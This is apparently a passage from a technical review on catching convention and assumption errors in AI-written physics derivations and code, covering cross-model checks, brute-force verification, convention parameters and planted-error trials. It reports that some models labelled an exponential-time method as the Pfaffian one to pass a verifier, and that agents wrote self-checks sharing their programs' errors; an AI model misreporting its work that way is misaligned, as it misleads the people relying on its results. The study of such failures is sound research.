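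Other results from the experiment also suggest that using a different model is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude in a fresh session scored highest on code, although every other model scored higher than Claude on documents. If the errors Claude found had been unrelated to those GPT-5.4 found, the mixed pair should have found 64% of the errors instead of 57%. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain from mixing models, because two thirds of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, and the matching program may have undercounted errors found in English reviews.

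### A second model as an opponent

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes a procedure for economic theory that resembles the checking of a physics derivation. Claude Opus 4.8 proposes a result, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, tries to refute it, and a person decides which objections are valid. Simulations with random data run alongside. Koren applied this to a scheme for discouraging grade inflation at universities, and it overturned three of Claude's claims:

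- Claude claimed that a method of adjusting grades removed the incentive to take easy courses in every sample. Codex found a small counterexample, and the claim survived only as a statement about averages.
- Claude claimed that payments to instructors could always add up to zero. Codex proved this impossible.
- Claude claimed that the adjustment had to leave out the student's own data to be neutral on average. The standard method already had that property, and a simulation confirmed it.

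The proof about payments shows the kind of error a second derivation can expose. To keep instructors honest, the scheme pays each one an amount that cancels the benefit of attracting students, plus a term that depends only on the other instructors' grades. If the payments sum to zero, the total of the cancelling parts must equal a sum of terms that each omit one instructor's grade. Differentiating once with respect to every instructor's grade makes each of those terms vanish, but for two instructors with equal enrolment the cancelling parts leave βη²/2, where β and η measure how much instructors value enrolment and how strongly grades attract students.

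All three were errors of logic, not of convention. Koren reports that Codex found real mistakes but also flagged standard conventions as errors and demanded unnecessary generality. The rule in *Theorist Toolbox* is to treat each objection as a lead and look for a concrete counterexample or a specific step that doesn't follow.

Koren doesn't report how often Codex caught errors. Koren also didn't give the same instructions to a second Claude session, so the adversarial instructions may have mattered as much as the change of model. Two other runs, both using Claude, independently derived the same formula for how one student's choice of courses affects the accuracy of everyone's grades. Koren takes some reassurance from this but warns that the runs share the biases of a single model.

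### Defaults and slips

None of these studies separates convention errors from other mistakes, so we can only infer whether a different model would repeat a misplaced 2π. That depends on why the error occurred.

Suppose a question uses an unusual convention, and each model reverts to the textbook one in a fraction *a* of its answers. If the derivation has reverted, a check by another model will also revert with probability *a*. When *a* is 90%, changing models exposes the error only one time in ten, even if neither model influenced the other. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programmers who find the same inputs hard.

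A second model has no particular reason to repeat an accidental slip, such as a factor of 2 lost in long algebra. Suppose the second model makes a convention error of its own 20% of the time, and two such errors match 30% of the time, as in the earlier example with four possible factors. It then repeats the first model's error in 6% of cases and exposes it in the other 94%.

The results of Lu, Teehan and colleagues fit this division, because judges helped more on mathematical and logical problems than on factual recall. A model judging a recalled fact needs much the same knowledge as the solver, but it can often tell that a step is wrong by working through it. The results from Schwartz's project also fit, because the three models caught some of one another's mistakes but all failed to deal with the leftover log(4π).

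Many conventions have no single dominant version. For instance, textbooks differ on the sign of the Levi-Civita tensor, so two models may use opposite conventions, and their results will differ by a sign. That mismatch exposes an error if one model has mixed definitions from two books, but otherwise it may be a false alarm.

It would be fairly easy to test directly whether different models share defaults more than slips. Liu and colleagues already have answers from 39 models to questions that specify a normalization other than the familiar one. The test would involve counting how often models from different companies fell back on the same familiar answer, and comparing that with how often their other wrong answers matched.

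## Designing a check that does not share the choice

A second model may use the same textbook defaults as the first, so having it write the check doesn't guarantee that the check tests a particular choice. It is more direct to identify the choices and design the check to test them.

AI agents often fail to design such checks for themselves. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 faulty programs that AI agents had submitted as finished. The programs were for finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it deforms. According to AI judges, 28.5% of the agents' own checks shared an error or an unvalidated assumption with the program. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to work out the expected results.

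### Listing the choices

The physicist starts by listing every convention and assumption in the derivation, then asks what the check would have shown if each one had been wrong. If the check would have given the same number, it does not test that choice.

Asking this question would have exposed another of the faulty checks. GPT-5.6 Luna's check accepted any displacement within a tolerance larger than the expected displacement, so a structure that did not move at all would have passed.

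For the particle in a thermal bath, where the formula gives a velocity variance of 1 and the program prints 1.005, a short list might look like this:

| Choice | Formula and program if the choice is wrong | Does the check test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating over ordinary, not angular, frequency | 6.28 and 1.005 | Yes |
| Reading the noise strength as two-sided | 0.5 and 0.503 | No |
| Assuming that molecular impacts have no memory | 1 and 1.005 | No |

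A physicist can also test whether a check would catch an error in a choice by making that choice wrong on purpose and rerunning the comparison. Software engineers call this mutation testing. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends it for AI-written code, because tests that pass on correct code may also pass on incorrect code.

A test for a shared error has to change the choice at the source that both the derivation and the numerical check use. Halving the noise strength in the formula alone produces a mismatch, which makes the check seem effective. Halving it in a parameter file that both use leaves them in agreement, which shows that the check cannot detect an error in that value.

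*ASCEND* (2026), a paper on AI agents for scientific computing, reports a trial of this kind with ten planted defects and three harmless changes. The trial exposed one real gap. The check set its tolerance by the precision it observed instead of the precision the task required, so it accepted a run that had silently switched from double to single precision.

### Computing the quantity from its definition

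The fewer results the check code takes from the theory, the fewer choices it can share with the derivation. A program that blurs a spectral line by summing f(x−y)g(y) on a grid can't misapply the convolution theorem, because it doesn't use it. Brute force like this is often feasible for small systems even when large ones would take too much computation.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems*, used it to check AI-written solutions in statistical mechanics. Their six problems concern versions of the Ising model, in which each of n spins is either +1 or −1. The thermal properties follow from the partition function,

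Z = Σ e^(−βH(s)),

where H(s) is the energy of one arrangement s of the spins and β is the inverse temperature. The sum runs over all 2ⁿ arrangements, so physicists look for a way to map the problem onto a model they already know how to solve.

An AI model had to name the type of solution, state how its running time grows with n, and write a program that computes Z. A verifier then computed Z for systems of 6 to 16 spins by summing over every arrangement, at most 65,536 terms. It accepted the program if the two values of Z agreed to within one part in a million. Otherwise it reported how many tests had failed and roughly how large the error was, but not the correct value.

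Sign errors caused large mismatches, and the models could usually repair them from this feedback. All eight model configurations passed the numerical test on every problem within five rounds, but some of the passing answers had the wrong classification. One problem on a flat grid can be solved with Pfaffians (relatives of the determinant) in time that grows as n³. Some models submitted an exponential-time method but labelled it as the Pfaffian one. Both methods give the same Z, so the verifier could not detect the wrong label. Timing the programs on larger grids could have exposed it.

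A brute-force check doesn't test the definition it starts from. If the derivation and the verifier both use the wrong sign for the coupling J between neighbouring spins, their results will match. In an open chain of spins, comparing the partition function Z misses the error even when only one of them has the wrong sign, because Z does not depend on the sign of J. For two spins, Z is 4 cosh(βJ), which is 6.17 for both βJ = 1 and βJ = −1. The average product of the two spins would be a better quantity to compare, because it equals tanh(βJ), which is +0.762 for βJ = 1 and −0.762 for βJ = −1.

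### Trying each convention on a known case

Before relying on a library function or a remembered formula, a physicist can try it on a problem with a known answer. The contraction of two Levi-Civita tensors that exposed the muon error was a test of this kind. For Fourier transforms, a convenient case is the Gaussian e^(−x²/2):

| Convention | Transform at frequency 0 | Transform at frequency 1 |
|---|---|---|
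| Symmetric, angular frequency | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Unnormalized, angular frequency | 2.507 | 1.520 |
| Unnormalized, ordinary frequency | 2.507 | 0.000000007 |

The transform's value at zero frequency gives the factor in front of the integral, and its value at frequency 1 shows whether the transform uses angular or ordinary frequency. Neither value depends on the sign of the exponent, because the Gaussian is symmetric. Moving the peak to x = 1 gives the transform a phase of −1 or +1 radian at angular frequency 1, depending on that sign.

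The known case must be one where the possible conventions give different answers. For example, passing k to an elliptic-integral function that expects k² still gives the right value at k = 0, because k and k² are equal there. A test at k = 0.707 would reveal the mistake.

In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an AI system tested its new methods on solved problems before trying them on open ones. These tests exposed a defective library routine and a sign error, either of which might otherwise have been mistaken for a feature of the mathematics.

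Checking a program against one known solution may not be enough. In an example from Hamdi and colleagues, a program for a rubber-like material matched an exact solution to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A separate tester model then shifted every boundary point by the same distance in the same direction, which should shift every interior point identically. One interior point moved differently, which led to the discovery of a wrong derivative in the code.

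Such tests show what a tool does, but not whether the derivation uses the right input. For example, a Fourier routine that passes the Gaussian test can still be given a misread noise strength.

### Comparing with an outside reference

All these tests can miss an error in the specification. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) had AI agents simulate an electrode that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The agents worked from a written guide that contained all the equations. In one copy of the guide, the researchers consistently left out a correction for how the electrode's pores slow diffusion.

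The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, never found the error. The simulation converged, and electric charge balanced to 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The finished model also reproduced the experimental data, because fitting the reaction rate to those data compensated for most of the error. The error showed in the fitted rate parameter, which was 41% below that of every other build.

Castro and colleagues recommend comparing such a model with an independent program, an analytical limit or a measurement that was not part of the fit. They used their equivalent model in COMSOL, a commercial simulation package, to find silent errors in the guide. Since both models treat the electrode as one-dimensional, their agreement can't test that simplification.

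*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) measured how much comparison with a reference model adds to more general tests, using 45 defects planted in correct factory simulations. Building and running the models exposed 4 of the defects, general tests such as whether items are conserved exposed 11, and comparison with a reference model exposed 32.

A reference may also need to cover many parameter values. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) compared two medical physics programs that an AI coding assistant had written from the same specification. The programs agreed to about one part in 10¹⁵ on 60,000 problems. But Nusrat later read the official report on radiation shielding and found that one of the specification's rules differed from the report.

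The wall of a treatment room has to stop both radiation leaking from the machine and radiation scattered by the patient. If the two need walls of similar thickness, the rule is to add a layer that would halve the radiation. The report uses the halving thickness for leakage, but the specification used the one for whichever source needed the thicker wall. The two versions gave noticeably different answers in only 2 of 20 test problems, so a comparison on one of these problems, chosen at random, would have had a 90% chance of missing the error.

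The reference must also depend on the choice in question. Nusrat's code for setting a treatment beam reproduced four published examples to within 0.3%, but the relevant examples measure the beam's output from a different point, where a distance correction is unnecessary, so they can't show whether the code applies that correction properly.

### Giving the two sides opposite conventions

A derivation and its check code can use different conventions. The derivation might use the symmetric Fourier transform and the code the unnormalized one, or they might use opposite metric signatures. Each calculation stays in its own convention throughout, and the physicist converts only the final results.

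Using a different Fourier convention in the numerical check turns some shared errors into mismatches. If the derivation and the check both use the symmetric transform and both omit the √(2π) from the convolution theorem, they give the same wrong peak height for the blurred line. The theorem has no such factor under the unnormalized transform, so a check that uses it gives the correct height, which differs from the derived one.

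A peak height needs no conversion because it is an observable. For the transform at k = 0, the physicist multiplies the symmetric-convention result of 1.000 by √(2π) before comparing it with 2.507. Converting earlier would mean passing an intermediate result from the derivation to the program, along with any error in it.

Littlewood and Miller's model gives some theoretical support for deliberate differences of this kind. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the experimental evidence for such "forced diversity" scarce. That evidence comes from ordinary software rather than physics.

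Using opposite conventions in the derivation and the check doesn't expose a false assumption, because the small-angle approximation is equally wrong in any notation. It also works only if both follow the conventions they were given. Claude kept returning to textbook conventions in Schwartz's project, so it is worth running a known case to confirm which convention the finished code uses.

Converting between conventions can be awkward and can cause errors of its own. *Automate the geometric SMEFT at dimension eight* (2026) uses FeynRules, a package that derives the interactions in a particle theory, but with the opposite sign in the covariant derivative (the derivative that includes the effect of a force field). Converting requires reversing both that sign and the sign of the field. Reversing only one would reverse the field's effect on matter.

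Most conversion errors make the derivation and the check disagree. Suppose the conversion goes wrong in 10% of comparisons. A correct derivation and a correct check will then disagree 10% of the time, and someone will have to find out why. A wrong derivation compared with a correct check will pass only if the conversion error cancels the derivation's error. Even if that happened in 30% of faulty conversions, only 3% of these derivations would pass.

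*SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a programming benchmark, gives an example in which the problem statement defined a boundary's sign by the outward direction, while the reference solution used the positive direction of each axis. Programs that followed the statement got the opposite sign from the reference on three of the four sides. They failed the test unfairly, but a failure gives people a reason to look for the cause.

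The greater danger is that someone adjusts the conversion until the results match. Writing down the conversion factor before the comparison and testing it on a Gaussian makes this harder.

### Keeping the convention as a parameter

A calculation can also test itself if the convention stays in it as a variable. Changing the variable must not change any observable.

For the metric signature, let s be +1 in (+−−−) and −1 in (−+++). The squared four-momentum of a particle is then s(E² − |p|²) = s m², and the wave operator is

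□ = s(∂²/∂t² − ∇²).

The Klein-Gordon equation becomes

(□ + s m²)φ = 0.

To find the frequency of a wave, substitute φ = e^(i(kx − ωt)). Two time derivatives multiply φ by −ω², and two space derivatives multiply it by −k², so

s(−ω² + k²) + s m² = 0.

Every term contains s. Dividing by it leaves ω² = k² + m², which is the same in both signatures.

Now suppose that someone has hard-coded the mass term as m², without the s. The condition becomes

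s(−ω² + k²) + m² = 0,

and because 1/s equals s, this gives

ω² = k² + s m².

With k = 2 and m = 1, the frequency is 2.236 for s = +1 and 1.732 for s = −1. A physicist can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right frequency, because a choice of notation can't affect how fast a field oscillates.

The important comparison here is between two runs of the same calculation, one at s = +1 and one at s = −1, because if the derivation and the code both have the hard-coded term, they match each other at both values.

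| Mass term in the equation | ω² for s = +1 | ω² for s = −1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| s m² (correct) | k² + m² | k² + m² | No change, and the result is right |
| m² | k² + m² | k² − m² | The change reveals the error |
| −m² | k² − m² | k² + m² | The change reveals the error |
| −s m² | k² − m² | k² − m² | No change, but the result is wrong |

As the last row shows, the test finds places where the parameter is missing, but not a sign that is wrong in both signatures. To catch that error, the physicist can set k to zero and confirm that ω equals m.

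A program that ignores s also passes, so it is useful to confirm that a quantity that depends on s does change. For example, the squared four-momentum should switch from m² to −m². *Two-component spinor techniques and Feynman rules for quantum field theory and supersymmetry* (2008), a review available in a version for each signature, lists which objects change sign and which don't.

In *A resource for signs and Feynman diagrams of the Standard Model*, Romão and Silva (2012) give all the rules for calculating particle reactions with each sign choice written as a parameter, η, equal to +1 or −1. A table lists the values used in nearly 40 books and reviews. They compared their rules with six complete published sets and found at least one discrepancy in each of three sets, mostly an overall sign. One parameter concerns "ghosts", auxiliary fields that never appear as incoming or outgoing particles,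 and this parameter must drop out of every physical result.

GRACE, a program that calculates particle reactions automatically, checks numerically that its physical results do not depend on the choice of gauge. *GRACE at ONE-LOOP* explains that the generated code keeps the gauge parameters as variables. Individual diagrams may depend on these parameters, but their sum must not, so an error in one diagram can keep the dependence from cancelling.

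According to *Implementation of the Non-Linear Gauge into GRACE*, the code also has a variable for the infinite combination 1/ε − γ + log(4π). The developers pick random gauge parameters and compute the result twice, once with this variable set to zero and once with it set to another value. If the two results differ, part of the combination hasn't cancelled.

The same idea works for units. In a Python package by Byrnes, the metre, kilogram, second, coulomb and kelvin are random numbers that change with each new session. A calculation with consistent units gives the same answer every time, but if it adds a length to a mass, the answer changes between sessions. For the pendulum, this check would expose a formula with g and L swapped, but not a missing factor of 2. The package also doesn't track radians, so it can't detect a misplaced 2π.

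### Relaxing one simplification at a time

A parameter can also test an assumption, but then the result may legitimately change. The size of the change shows how much the assumption matters.

In the pendulum program, one can replace θ with (1 − λ)θ + λ sin θ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lengthens the period by 18% at an amplitude of 90 degrees but by only 0.1% at 7 degrees.

Some simplifications have to be removed together. The thermal-bath calculation assumes that molecular impacts have no memory. If the programmer lets each impact persist for a time of about 0.1 but changes nothing else, the variance falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.909. This result is wrong for a particle in equilibrium, where equipartition requires a variance of 1. The same molecules cause both the impacts and the friction, so the friction needs the same memory. Adding it returns the variance to 1.

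Castro and colleagues built their electrode model in five stages, adding physics at each one. When they allowed carbon dioxide to run low, the predicted current fell. When they let more of it dissolve from the gas, the current rose again. Relaxing both simplifications at once would have hidden part of each effect because they change the current in opposite directions, so it is better to relax them separately first.

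This method can test only the assumptions on the list, and only if somebody knows the fuller physics well enough to program it. If the result barely changes, that is good evidence that the simplification is acceptable at the values tested, but it is no evidence about other values.

### Measuring the benefit with planted errors

Researchers could measure how much these precautions help by planting known convention errors in derivations and counting how often different checks expose them. They could compare checks from the same session as the derivation, from a fresh session, from a different model, and in the opposite convention.

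No published experiment appears to have made this comparison for physics, and the closest studies each cover a small part of it. Castro and colleagues planted one error in each of four builds and used the same arrangement every time. The agent corrected a reversed sign and a wrong unit without help, because each contradicted another part of the guide. It needed a hint to find a term missing from a conservation law, and it never found a missing pore correction.

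Hamdi and colleagues let a separate model write tests without seeing the code. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, the estimated chance of three correct programs in a row was 88.8%, the highest in the study. But they did not test either model alone with the same tools, so the gain could come from the models, the isolation or the extra testing.

Nusrat's planted errors come closest to a shared choice. For some treatments, the beam time must be corrected for the distance between two reference points, and without this correction it is 3.0% to 6.5% too long. In 20 cases, Nusrat showed several models a result with this error and asked whether it was right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which always left out the correction in its own calculations, accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of 20 correct ones. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which always included the correction,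 rejected all 20 wrong results.

Claude Opus 5.5 also included the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, yet it accepted 6 of the wrong results. It also rejected 5 correct results in favour of values without the correction, so it wasn't simply copying the number it was shown. A model's record on its own calculations is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it will check someone else's.

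A proper trial would need many more errors than these. To tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 75%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each arrangement needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 150

planted errors. Comparing all four arrangements with one another involves six comparisons, and a correspondingly stricter threshold raises the number to about 230. To tell 60% from 65% would take nearly 1,500. These figures assume separate problems. Song's 150 planted errors came five to a document, so they carry somewhat less information than 150 errors in 150 documents.

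The choice of inserted errors matters as much as their number. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, warns that simple algebra can expose a randomly flipped sign without any understanding of the physics. Some of the errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) can be exposed this way, such as a flipped sign that contradicts a more general formula in the same paper. Abram recommends errors that are consistent throughout but physically wrong. For a convention error, this means carrying a wrong factor of 2π through every later line of the derivation.

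Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on AI-written database queries. The checks stopped 70% to 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

This difference would probably be larger for shared conventions. A model in a fresh session never sees an error planted in the derivation, so its check will nearly always expose the error unless the model happens to make the same mistake. A trial that used only planted errors would therefore measure only the benefit of preventing copying. To include errors that come from training, the researchers should also use derivations that models got wrong without being prompted to, such as those where a model reverted to a familiar normalization.

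The trial should include correct derivations too, because a check that always disagrees would catch every error. Nusrat estimated how often an alarm would be correct if only 1% of calculations were wrong. For the seven weakest of the 12 models, at most 9% of the alarms raised from a result alone would point to a real error.
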